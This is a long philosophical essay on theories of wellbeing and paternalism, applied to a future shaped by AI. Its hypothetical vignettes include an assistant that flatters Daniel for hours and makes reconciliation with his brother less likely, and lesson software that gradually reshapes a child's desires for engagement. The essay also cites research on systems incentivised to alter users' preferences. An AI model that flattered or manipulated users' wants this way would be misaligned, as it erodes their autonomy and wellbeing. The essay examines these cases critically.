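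Heathwood doubts that the drug example works. It is hard to imagine wanting something badly, noticing that it is happening, still wanting it, and getting no pleasure from it. Parfit himself thinks that a pleasure is an experience people want while they are having it, which would make the injections pleasant. The addict would then be much like someone who craves a coffee every morning and always gets one. The addict also wishes not to be addicted, but Heathwood compares this to a person from a severe religious background who wishes not to enjoy some innocent pleasure. It isn't obvious that the wish should outweigh the pleasure.

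The coffee comparison is persuasive about Parfit's drug, but less so about Daniel. Parfit stipulates that the rest of the addict's day stays the same, whereas Daniel's three hours of conversation each night took up time, and the flattery made a reconciliation less likely. A summative theorist could also say that Daniel's life went badly if his frustrated desires for the restaurant and his brother were strong enough. The two theories differ most clearly when the satisfied urges are very strong or very numerous, and an AI system tuned for engagement would tend to produce such urges.

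Parfit also objects to adding up because he would rather have fifty superb years than an endless life that was only just worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. A summative theory favours the mild life if it lasts long enough. Heathwood replies that doubling a life's length while making each year 95% as good seems to improve it, and that the same is true of every further doubling. After sixty doublings, each year is less than 5% as good as at the start, but it is hard to say which doubling made the life worse.

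### When the whole-life desires change too

Unlike Parfit's addict, who regrets the addiction every day, Ines doesn't regret anything about how her lesson software moved her from the cello to composing games. If someone asked her at thirty what kind of life she wanted overall, she would describe the one she has, so her life passes the global test. The test protects people whose plans stay the same under the influence, but the software changed Ines's plans along with her daily wants.

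A desire theorist can still criticise what happened to Ines. Parfit describes staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. That doesn't show he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either. He thinks we should compare how strongly he would have preferred each evening if he had chosen it. If he would have been only mildly glad about the party but is very glad about the play, he was right to stay in. Similarly, if Ines is mildly glad to have her games and would have been very glad to play in an orchestra, her life went worse than it could have, although she will never think so.

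This criticism disappears if the software works better. Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers to move you permanently to a city you don't like, with a career that bores you and friends you would never have picked. But you also get a "complacency pill", which gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. The new life satisfies far more of your desires than the old one would have.

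Almost nobody would take the pill. Heathwood wouldn't either, but he thinks the new life would be better for the person who took it. Judging both lives by your current desires would avoid this conclusion, but Heathwood gives two reasons not to. It would imply that someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it, is better off with their usual dull dinner. It would also make the new life worse for you if you refused the pill and better for you if you took it, because taking it would replace your current desires with the new ones.

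The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* takes the other side. It considers a pill that makes an already happy person drop their career, goals and loved ones for greater satisfaction, and argues that taking it could be worse for someone who would prefer to honour their existing attachments. Many people would agree about their own families. The argument is harder to apply to a twelve-year-old, whose attachments will change a great deal whatever anyone does.

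If Heathwood is right, an AI system that gave everyone strong desires for things that are easy to supply, and then supplied those things, would make each person's life go better. Readers who find this absurd have a reason to doubt that satisfying desires is all that matters, or at least to think that the origin of the desires matters too.

### The fox, the grapes and people who expect little

Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with poverty and oppression. The usual starting point is a fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Jon Elster (2016) uses the fox to question the view that society should give people what they prefer. On that view, if the fox doesn't want the grapes, he loses nothing when they are kept from him. But he stopped wanting them only because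 he was sure he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for denying him the grapes.

The economist Amartya Sen applied this idea to people. As Gabriel quotes him, someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than someone who grew up in better circumstances. Sen used a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty of the widows, although Sen thought the widows were more deprived.

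In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust, and then they started demanding water and electricity. Anyone who judged the programme by the women's satisfaction would probably have concluded that it did harm.

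The same cases are also a problem for hedonists if the people in them have come to feel all right. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats adaptation as a problem for both happiness and desire-satisfaction accounts of wellbeing. The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Gabriel argues that an AI system that learns from the preferences of people who have never been able to hope for much will act on data that reflects the discrimination against them. For example, an assistant might notice that a woman never asks about seeing a doctor and conclude that she doesn't want to see one.

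It is easy to diagnose an adaptive preference in someone else too quickly. Serene Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, warns against this, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may not prefer it. She may have decided that she would lose her income and physical safety if she angered him. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

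Khader rejects Elster's idea that adaptive preferences are irrational and form unconsciously. For her, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She wants development workers to discuss with the people concerned what flourishing would mean for them, instead of deciding it in advance. The reviewer objects that when someone is only making the best of bad options, the problem is the options rather than the preference, so calling the preference adaptive is confusing.

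Dale Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. This is plausible, because people often adapt harmlessly. A fifteen-year-old who isn't good enough to play professional football may train as a physiotherapist and come to prefer it, and nobody thinks this needs correcting. The malnourished women's acceptance of their situation is disturbing because they were hungry. But a desire theorist can't easily say so, since on that theory hunger is bad for people only if it frustrates something they want.

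### What separates bad shaping from an ordinary upbringing

Nobody put the cello out of Ines's reach, so she isn't quite in the fox's position. We can compare her with an imagined neighbour, Clara, whose parents played Bach at breakfast and took her to concerts, and who grew up wanting to play in an orchestra. Clara didn't choose her influences either. If something went wrong with Ines and not with Clara, we should be able to say what it was.

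One answer depends on where the want came from. Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) starts from Elster's contrast between the fox and a person who knowingly trains themselves to want what they can have. Colburn thinks the fox's preference is bad because it has a covert explanation, one that has to stay hidden to work. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film. People who then want ice cream in the interval believe they want it for its taste, and the pictures couldn't explain their desire in the same way if they knew about them.

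This probably doesn't apply to Ines. If the software had told her at twelve that she was getting more games because she rated those days higher, she would probably have said "good" and carried on. The software didn't announce its influence, but that influence didn't depend on secrecy. A nastier program might have scheduled the cello for evenings when she was tired, so that she would come to think she disliked it. That would have stopped working if she had found out. The nastier program would fail Colburn's test, but the one Ines had may well pass, which is awkward for anyone who finds her actual case disturbing.

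In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Donald Bruckner replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with a preference just because it formed covertly. Someone might learn about the pictures and still want the ice cream. Bruckner cares more about whether the person would endorse the preference after thinking about it and how it formed. To apply this test to Ines, we would show her the software's records for the past eighteen years. The shaping was bad if she became furious and bought a cello, but not if she didn't mind.

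Bruckner's test has the advantage that Ines makes the decision, but she would be judging the software by standards it helped to form. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she were the sort of wife who did. On reflection, she thinks she should be more obedient, yet her reluctance seems more truly her own. The test faces a further difficulty if Ines asks the same software to summarise its records for her.

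A third answer is to look at what else the person could have had, which is part of Khader's definition. We could give Ines a good cello, a patient teacher and a year to try it. If she still preferred the games, we could hardly claim that she likes them only because she knows nothing else. Marta has in effect taken this test, since she spent two years carving stone before she settled on cards.

This seems the most informative of the three tests, because Ines would be comparing two things she had done. It still isn't neutral, since a year of cello lessons would shape her wants too. It also comes late, because at thirty she can take up the cello but probably can't become the player she would have been after eighteen years of practice. She would have learned more from a trial at thirteen, which the software could have offered. If she still preferred the games after a fair trial, Khader's definition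 wouldn't give us grounds to object, because nothing in a life of composing games conflicts with *basic* flourishing.

### Should AI developers stop aiming at preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers rely far too much on preferences. It criticises four assumptions that often go together: that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible; that rational agents maximise expected utility (the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability); that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

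The standard way to infer what people value from what they choose goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how reliably the person picks what they value more. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they get closer to always choosing the option they value most. Suppose that Ines picks the games over the cello nine times out of ten, and that β is 1. The model implies that the games are worth about 2.2 units more to her than the cello, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The calculation leaves out the eighteen years in which the software offered her more and more games. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, we can't even rule out from behaviour alone that a person is trying to frustrate their own preferences.

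Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a reasonable target when people's wants change because they have learned something. But people also drift, adapt to their surroundings, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and their new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. A system that serves someone's present preferences may also have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, a problem other researchers have modelled formally. To avoid that, developers would have to say which changes are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to do so.

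They propose that developers aim instead at the standards that go with a system's role. They think RLHF already comes close to this, because raters usually judge something like which answer follows the instructions better, rather than which answer they would want in their own lives. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It also lets their values change without manipulating them.

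By this standard, Ines's software did a bad job. She wanted to play the cello, and her lesson planner let the lessons turn into something else because she smiled more, which a good cello teacher wouldn't do. We can judge the software's conduct this way without deciding whether Ines is worse off at thirty, but we still wouldn't know whether a world full of people like her would be a loss.

Developers don't seem to have moved far in this direction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same criticism and observes that current methods for tuning language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. The proposal also depends on who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on them. That could work well now, while plenty of people still want to play the cello. But if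 AI had already shaped most people's wants, the negotiators would have grown up with software like Ines's and might see nothing wrong with it.

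## The objective-list view: contentment leaves out much of what makes a life good

Objective-list theorists can criticise Ines's life even if she has everything she wants. If playing music well with other people would have been good for her, she missed out on something good, even though she no longer cares about it.

The lists vary. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Pleasure is on most lists, so a list theorist can agree with a hedonist that Marta's swims and long lunches are good for her, but they disagree about whether anything else is.

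Aristotle thought a good life takes more than contentment. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that just as a flute player does well by playing the flute well, a human being does well by excelling at the activity characteristic of humans, which he takes to be living by reason. This argument is weak as it stands, because some things that only humans do, such as committing insurance fraud, don't make a life good. But Aristotle also says that nobody would choose to live with a child's mind for a whole lifetime, however much they enjoyed the things children enjoy, and this point doesn't depend on any view about what humans are for.

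Thomas Nagel gave this thought a modern form, quoted in Heathwood's *Subjective theories of well-being* (2014). A brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he still has. Nagel says most people would see this as a severe misfortune for the man himself, even though he doesn't mind. A hedonist can reply that the man used to have better pleasures, but the case still seems bad if we suppose he is happier now. A desire theorist could point to what the man used to want, but not if they judge the complacency pill by the desires people have after taking it.

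### The man who counts grass

Parfit used John Rawls's grass-counter as an objection to desire theories, but Rawls drew the opposite conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting grass and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to company. But if the man really can't enjoy anything else, and nobody can change this, Rawls concludes that a life arranged around counting grass is good for him.

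This seems wrong to many people, because a life spent counting grass seems wasted. But if a friend had the grass counter banned from every park so that he would do more mathematics, he would achieve more and enjoy nothing, and hardly anyone would think the friend had done him a favour. So the example is also evidence against any list on which enough achievement makes up for having no pleasure at all.

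A list theorist can accept both reactions. Counting grass may be the best life *available* to this man, just as a quiet life may be the best one available to someone after a serious injury. It can still be much worse than a life in which he enjoyed the mathematics. Some subjectivists (Heathwood's term for people who think nothing benefits us unless we have some positive attitude towards it) deny this. They say his life is good for him but not admirable or excellent, and that we confuse the two. That is plausible about the grass-counter, who at least is doing what he loves, but harder to believe about Nagel's patient, because we pity him, and pity is usually a response to how someone's life is going for them.

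Rawls thought few people would want to spend their lives counting blades of grass. According to his Aristotelian Principle, other things equal, people prefer activities that use more of their developed abilities, and they keep moving on to more complex ones until the strain of further practice outweighs the extra enjoyment. Even a prisoner with nothing else to do might invent elaborate ways of getting dressed. If Rawls is right, people in a contented future would often get bored with undemanding lives and start doing harder things without anyone telling them to. But the principle describes only a tendency, and people whose AI can always suggest something easy and pleasant may give up practising sooner.

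### How much is an achievement worth?

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has tried to say what makes some achievements and some knowledge better than others. In his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), he treats the two as a pair. Knowing something means your mind matches the world for good reasons rather than by luck, while achieving something means you have made the world match your mind. He thinks people in Nozick's experience machine lack both.

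He then offers a model, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. Suppose Marta carves a fountain by carving a basin and a figure, each of which takes two smaller steps. The four small steps are worth 1 unit each, the basin and the figure are worth 3 each, and the fountain is worth 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. The same arithmetic applies to knowledge, where a principle gains a unit for every fact it explains.

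Hurka suggests giving little value to an achievement whose steps are all of the same repetitive kind, even if it is difficult. Counting the grass on a very large lawn would then not count as a very valuable achievement for the grass-counter.

The exact numbers don't matter much, but the model helps explain what Ines lost. Her software gave her many short games in place of a project that would have taken years, in which each stage depended on the ones before. She may have succeeded at more things than a cellist would, but few of her successes built on one another.

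### Who decides what goes on the list?

Critics often complain that objective lists are arbitrary. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, replies that every theory of wellbeing has this problem. In Fletcher's view hedonism is a list with one item, and a hedonist can't say much about why pleasure and only pleasure is good for people. A desire theorist has the same trouble explaining why getting what you want is good for you.

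Fletcher's own list has six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. To check whether something else belongs, he imagines two people whose lives contain exactly the same goods, then adds the candidate to one life. If that life now seems better for the person living it, that is some evidence that the candidate belongs on the list. He leaves out knowledge because he suspects that when knowledge seems good for someone, they are really benefiting from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue.

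Martha Nussbaum built her list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she sought an answer that people from different traditions could accept. In *Women and Human Development* she names ten central capabilities, including health, the use of the senses and imagination, practical reason, relationships with others, play, and control over one's surroundings. She wants governments to secure these capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Someone who is fasting goes without food, as a starving person does, but could choose to eat. By this standard Marta isn't missing anything, because she could go back to carving tomorrow.

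These lists disagree about knowledge and about whether having an opportunity is enough, but they overlap a good deal. All of them include friendship or something like it, and none includes being flattered. They also needn't single out one way of living. L. W. Sumner, a Canadian philosopher, argued that no theory of wellbeing should treat some kinds of life as richer than others. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, rejects that rule but thinks a good list should allow for many kinds of good life, so Ines could have taken up some other pursuit instead of the cello.

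I think the more serious problem is that the lists usually come without weights.

Fletcher deliberately leaves open how much each good counts and whether a life can be good without some of them. So two people with the same list can disagree about whether a future without much achievement would be a small loss or a major one.

### Goods that leave a person cold

The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that an idea of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage them at all. Heathwood illustrates this with a man named Henry, who reads that knowledge is good for people and so learns a great deal about insects. He doesn't care about any of it and never will, and it is no use to him. It is hard to believe that Henry is better off for it.

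Fletcher answers that nobody can have the goods on his list while being indifferent to them. Nobody can be a friend without feeling affection, or achieve a goal without having aimed at it. This answers the Henry case, but it also weakens the list theorist's criticism of a contented future. Pushing Ines through cello lessons at thirty wouldn't benefit her much unless she came to care about the cello. A list theorist can still say that she would have been better off if she had gone on caring about it.

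Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists might each have seen half the truth. On this view knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty have little or no value for someone who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure in many other things has no value either, so the good is to have these things and take pleasure in them.

Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, points out that hybrid theories require more than having pleasure and an objective good at the same time. If you are bored by a poem but enjoy a chocolate while you read it, the enjoyment doesn't make the reading any better for you. You have to take pleasure *in* the poem, and the poem has to merit it. The reader doesn't decide whether it does, so Hurka thinks these theories are much more objective than they look.

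On this kind of theory, Tomas's cheerfulness is worth very little, because his apartment and his drug produce it whatever happens to him. In the theory's strictest form, the grass-counter's one pleasure would also count for nothing. A list that gives pleasure some value of its own avoids this conclusion.

### Sumner: happiness counts if it is informed and autonomous

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out the theory of wellbeing from Sumner's 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*. Sumner agreed with hedonists that nothing can benefit people without entering their experience, but he counted a person's satisfaction with their life as wellbeing only if it was informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if learning more wouldn't change the person's verdict on the parts of life that matter to them, and autonomous if it doesn't result from something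 like indoctrination or exploitation.

Consider a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were pretending. According to Sumner, if he had found out, he might have called his life a farce or said that it was great anyway, and either answer would have been authoritative. A list theorist would say that he lacked love and respect whichever answer he gave.

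Petersen objects that the information condition gives odd results for suffering. A man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that it was a toy. Your terror depended on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it apparently didn't make your life go worse. Sumner could apply the condition only to happiness, but he would then have to explain why false beliefs cancel the value of joy but not the badness of fear. Petersen also finds it unclear which judgement counts when a person's later judgements differ. At fifty, Daniel regrets his years with the flattering assistant, but he might feel differently at seventy.

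Sumner's theory explains what is wrong with Tomas's happiness, which depends on forged letters and a drug. It gives no clear answer about Ines, because Sumner didn't work out in detail what makes a person's values their own. Marta knows what she is giving up and nobody has manipulated her, so Sumner would take her word that her life is going well. He and a list theorist disagree most clearly about her.

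### What each of the four people lacks

Tomas lacks a relationship with his daughter and doesn't know it. He has little control over his moods, and he can't learn anything about his life from them. He might still do excellent work or have good friends, so on this view his life isn't necessarily worthless.

Daniel is missing his brother, his restaurant and an accurate picture of how he behaved in the quarrel. A list theorist would say that these losses were bad for him even during the years when he enjoyed the praise. But Daniel criticises his life himself, so it can be criticised without an objective list.

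Ines has friends, for all we know, and nobody has lied to her. She has also achieved some things in her composing games. But she lacks the abilities she would have developed as a cellist and what she could have achieved with them over many years. Whether she also lacks autonomy depends on how one distinguishes bad shaping from an ordinary upbringing.

Marta has her sister, her freedom and a clear understanding of her choice. She mainly lacks achievement, and even that is a matter of degree. Hurka adopts the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and he thinks difficult games are worth playing well for their own sake. So if Marta becomes a serious bridge player, she will replace some of what she lost when she gave up carving, but she won't if she plays something closer to rock, paper, scissors.

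### Purpose when machines do everything better

Marta gave up carving in a world where nobody needed her to carve. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about living in such a world, which he calls "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's review (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two stages. In the first, machines do all the paid work, and Bostrom thinks people could cope with that fairly well if their culture taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation.

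The second stage, "deep redundancy", is worse because it removes the practical reasons for leisure activities too. People no longer need to exercise, because tiny robots condition their muscles while they sleep, or to study, because an AI can edit the knowledge into their brains. A person can still go for a run, but not to get fit, since there is an easier and better way to do that. Purpose becomes scarce because most of our purposes depend on our effort being needed.

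Bostrom thinks that five sources of value would remain:

- Pleasure, which technology could make far more intense and varied than it is now.
- Rich experience, such as understanding great art or science with a mind improved for the task.
- Activity for its own sake. Nobody drinks tea to get to the end of the cup.
- Adopted purposes. A climber who decides to reach the top of Everest on foot has a reason to train, although a helicopter would be quicker.
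- Social and cultural ties, because people can want something from you in particular. A machine can't honour your grandmother's wish that her own descendants remember her.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of these solutions more convincing than others. One person could give another a way to make a difference by promising to be sad unless the other climbs Everest, but the reviewer calls this kind of solution a little gimmicky. The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift next year, a weightlifting contest would lose most of its interest.

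Bostrom also considers whether such lives could be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom answers that it might be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and people in his utopia would have excellent opportunities for that.

Hurka's account of games shows more exactly what would be missing. People in a world like this could play at farming or medicine, following the same complicated steps that farmers and doctors follow today. Succeeding would be difficult, so it would have some value. But they wouldn't feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have gone without, and Hurka thinks that doing so makes an activity better in itself. This is why he admires Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He still thinks that a world without need could be better on balance, and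 giving doctors something worthwhile to do wouldn't justify keeping malaria going.

Hammerton mainly criticizes Bostrom for never explaining how to weigh these goods against each other. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but we can't know whether they would without an account of how much each contributes to a life. Hammerton adds that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. These are fair objections, and they apply to most objective lists.

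The economist Robin Hanson complains on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom's goods are those of present-day Western academics, and that Bostrom says little about honour or having a great many descendants. Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning in human life is connected to work. Whether that is an objection to Bostrom's view depends on what counts as work. Marta's carving was skilled and tiring, and it produced something solid, though nobody paid her for it or needed the result.

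### What surveys of flourishing can measure

Psychologists often measure happiness by asking people how satisfied they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* says that many psychologists seem to assume a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it, although some explicitly prefer an Aristotelian view.

The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, measures more than contentment. It surveyed about 200,000 people in 22 countries, with annual follow-ups planned for five years. Its flourishing index has twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10, with two each on happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. Indonesia had the highest national average, a little over 8, and Japan the lowest, a little under 6. Several richer countries scored well on financial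 security but less well on meaning and relationships.

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener had found something similar in 2014, using Gallup data on about 140,000 people in 132 countries. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Differences in religiosity seemed to explain much of this. A comparison between countries can't show that getting richer makes anyone's life feel less meaningful, and people could answer the question about meaning only with a yes or a no. But the result suggests that a society could become more satisfied without gaining in everything else people care about.

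These surveys still measure how people think their lives are going. People answering a question about close relationships report whether they are content with them, and Tomas would say that he is. His drug might also lead him to report that his life is full of meaning.

Suppose a second Tomas were exactly like the first, except that his daughter really does write to him. Both men would give the same answers to all twelve questions, whether the forgery makes the first man's life much worse or makes no difference to it. Researchers could find out whether he has a real relationship with his daughter by checking who wrote the letters, but they couldn't learn from his answers whether having one is good for him apart from how it feels. If they explained the forgery to other people and asked whose life was better, they would be collecting judgements about a thought experiment, as philosophers already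 do with the experience machine.

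## The anti-paternalist view: nobody is entitled to call other people's contentment a failure

If an objective-list theorist told Marta that her life lacked achievement, she might say that it was none of their business. Many people would say the same to anyone who called a contented future a failure. If billions of adults like the way they live, it can seem arrogant for a philosopher or an AI company to tell them they are missing something. But "none of your business" could mean several things:

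- Nobody may interfere with how Marta lives, even if her life could be better.
- Other people are badly placed to tell whether her life could be better.
- There is no standard except Marta's own by which her life could be a failure.

Someone can accept that nobody may interfere and still think Marta is missing something. If outsiders are poor judges, they should be less confident that she is missing something, but she still might be. Only the claim that her life can be judged solely by her own standard gives a reason to deny the loss altogether, and only if her life meets that standard.

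### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will be good for them. Hiding Marta's playing cards so that she goes back to carving would be paternalistic, but telling her that she is wasting her talent isn't, because she can ignore you. Lying can also be paternalistic, as in Dworkin's example of a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he actually died a ghastly death.

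Many people who reject hard paternalism accept soft paternalism. Suppose a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

Weak paternalists interfere only with people's means. They would make someone who cares more about safety than convenience wear a seat belt. Strong paternalists also interfere with people's goals, so they would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he would rather feel the wind in his hair. Forcing Marta to carve would be both hard and strong paternalism, because she knows what she is giving up and disagrees about what is worth having.

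A law can also restrict one group to protect another. Banning the manufacture of cigarettes restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers who have accepted the risk. Gerald Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. A ban on selling flattering AI assistants would be similar if users knew about the flattery and wanted it. If they didn't know, the ban would be closer to ordinary consumer protection.

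### Mill and Feinberg on leaving people alone

The classic argument against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society could use force or moral pressure against someone only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

In *Paternalism*, an article that predates his encyclopedia entry of the same title, Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is that people do better overall when others leave them to choose. This supports only a presumption against interfering, since interference will sometimes work. The second is that free choice is valuable in itself, and Dworkin thinks even this allows some paternalism.

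Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, reconstructs part of Mill's case as the "moral muscles" argument:

1. The highest good for people is not enjoyment or passive contentment but the development of human abilities such as perception, judgement and feeling.
2. Like muscles, these abilities improve only with use.
3. Using them means constantly making choices, which requires the freedom to make foolish ones.
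4. So interfering with people's choices stunts the abilities that make their lives good.

This argument is hard to use in defense of a contented future, because its premise is that contentment isn't enough. In the same book, Mill complained that most people are satisfied with existing ways of life and can't see why those ways shouldn't be good enough for everybody. If people let their assistants make every decision, Mill would have opposed forcing them to stop, but he would also have thought their lives were going badly. The Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* makes the same point about AI, arguing that a life in which a system made all the right choices for you might be pleasant but wouldn't be yours in the way that matters.

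Feinberg argues instead that a person's right to run their own life outranks their own good, so his argument doesn't depend on what choosing does for people. He compares a person to a sovereign country, which others may not invade for neglecting its own culture, even if the invasion would improve things. If people have no right to make mistakes, they don't really govern themselves. Feinberg imagines a bachelor who works hard all day and drinks himself into a stupor every evening. He has no family to neglect and is fresh for work each morning. He could have spent those evenings developing his talents, and colleagues who like him may be sad for him, but Feinberg says nobody may force him to stop.

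Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks it is fanatical to treat this right as absolute. A law requiring seat belts and a theocracy that dictates every important choice are both paternalistic, but the theocracy takes away far more of people's control over their lives. Arneson thinks we should interfere when the interference is very slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous. This is hard to deny for seat belts, since most people agree that death is bad, but it is much harder to apply to Marta, because the dispute is over whether the carving would be a great good for her at all.

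### Regretting a choice you have no right to override

Suppose your adult son gives up medicine, which he was good at, to spend his days watching television. You could consistently think he was making a mistake, tell him so, and still believe you had no right to stop him. Velleman's *A Right of Self-Termination?* separates two similar principles in the debate about assisted suicide, and you could accept either without the other. The first gives a person the right to shorten their life in order to make it better. The second says that we should presume people are right about their own good.

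Mill wrote that it would be a great misunderstanding to read *On Liberty* as a doctrine of "selfish indifference", and he wanted people to make much more effort to promote each other's good. He thought we could offer someone reasons and encouragement, and even press these on them when they didn't want to listen, so long as the final decision was theirs.

The same goes for whole societies. If everyone in the contented future lived like Marta, nobody would be entitled to force people to carve stone. But a world without sculptors, scientists or serious musicians might still have lost something. People deciding today what AI systems should encourage could treat that possible loss as a reason to choose a different future, without forcing anyone.

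The political philosopher Jonathan Quong applies a similar restriction to governments. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he argues against liberal perfectionism, the view that a liberal state may promote ways of life because they are valuable. He thinks political principles are legitimate only if the state can justify them to all reasonable citizens, who will always disagree about what makes a life good. In the 3:16 interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he calls perfectionism the most plausible alternative to his own view.

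Quong also thinks that perfectionist policies tend to be paternalistic even when they don't coerce anyone. Suppose a government subsidises opera tickets because opera is good for people. If it does this instead of giving them the money because it expects them to spend the money badly, it treats them as poor managers of their own lives. On Quong's definition, an attempt to help someone is paternalistic when it rests on this kind of negative judgement about their ability to run their life. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that the definition makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. Friends and relatives act on small doubts about each other's judgement all the time, and treating every case as a wrong would be exhausting.

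If Quong is right, governments shouldn't act on the view that opera is better than television. He hasn't shown that the view is false, and he doesn't need to, so a citizen could accept his whole theory and still privately think that a society without opera had declined.

### How well placed are outsiders?

Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. He also thought that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it probably does so wrongly. He had governments and disapproving neighbours in mind, and he was surely right about them much of the time. A critic who has never met Marta doesn't know what lunch with her sister means to her.

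An AI assistant might be better informed. With a record of every conversation for ten years, it could notice that Daniel was always more bitter about his brother after a long evening of sympathy, which Daniel might have missed. So Mill's argument may weaken as these systems learn more about people. But the record wouldn't settle how much a brother should matter to Daniel compared with his pride. The assistant's extra information may not help with questions like that, and its developers might have their own reasons for preferring one answer.

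This is a good reason to be modest in judging individual lives, but a weaker reason to have no view about a whole future. If nobody in a population of billions ever finished anything difficult, we could be worried without knowing what is best for each person.

### Could there be no standard but one's own?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Justice and the Good Life* (1990), and later in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), that nothing can make your life better unless you endorse it as good. If the state forces an atheist to go to church every Sunday, and he still thinks worship is worthless, his life hasn't improved, even if God exists and is pleased by the worship. People sometimes mistake this view for the claim that each person sets the standard for their own life.

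If this is right, a lot of paternalism defeats its own purpose. But endorsement is only a necessary condition. Ronald Dworkin thought people could be wrong about what makes a life good, so endorsing something doesn't guarantee that it has any value. Marta's approval of her life means that playing cards can benefit her, but not that it is as good for her as carving would have been if she had gone on loving it.

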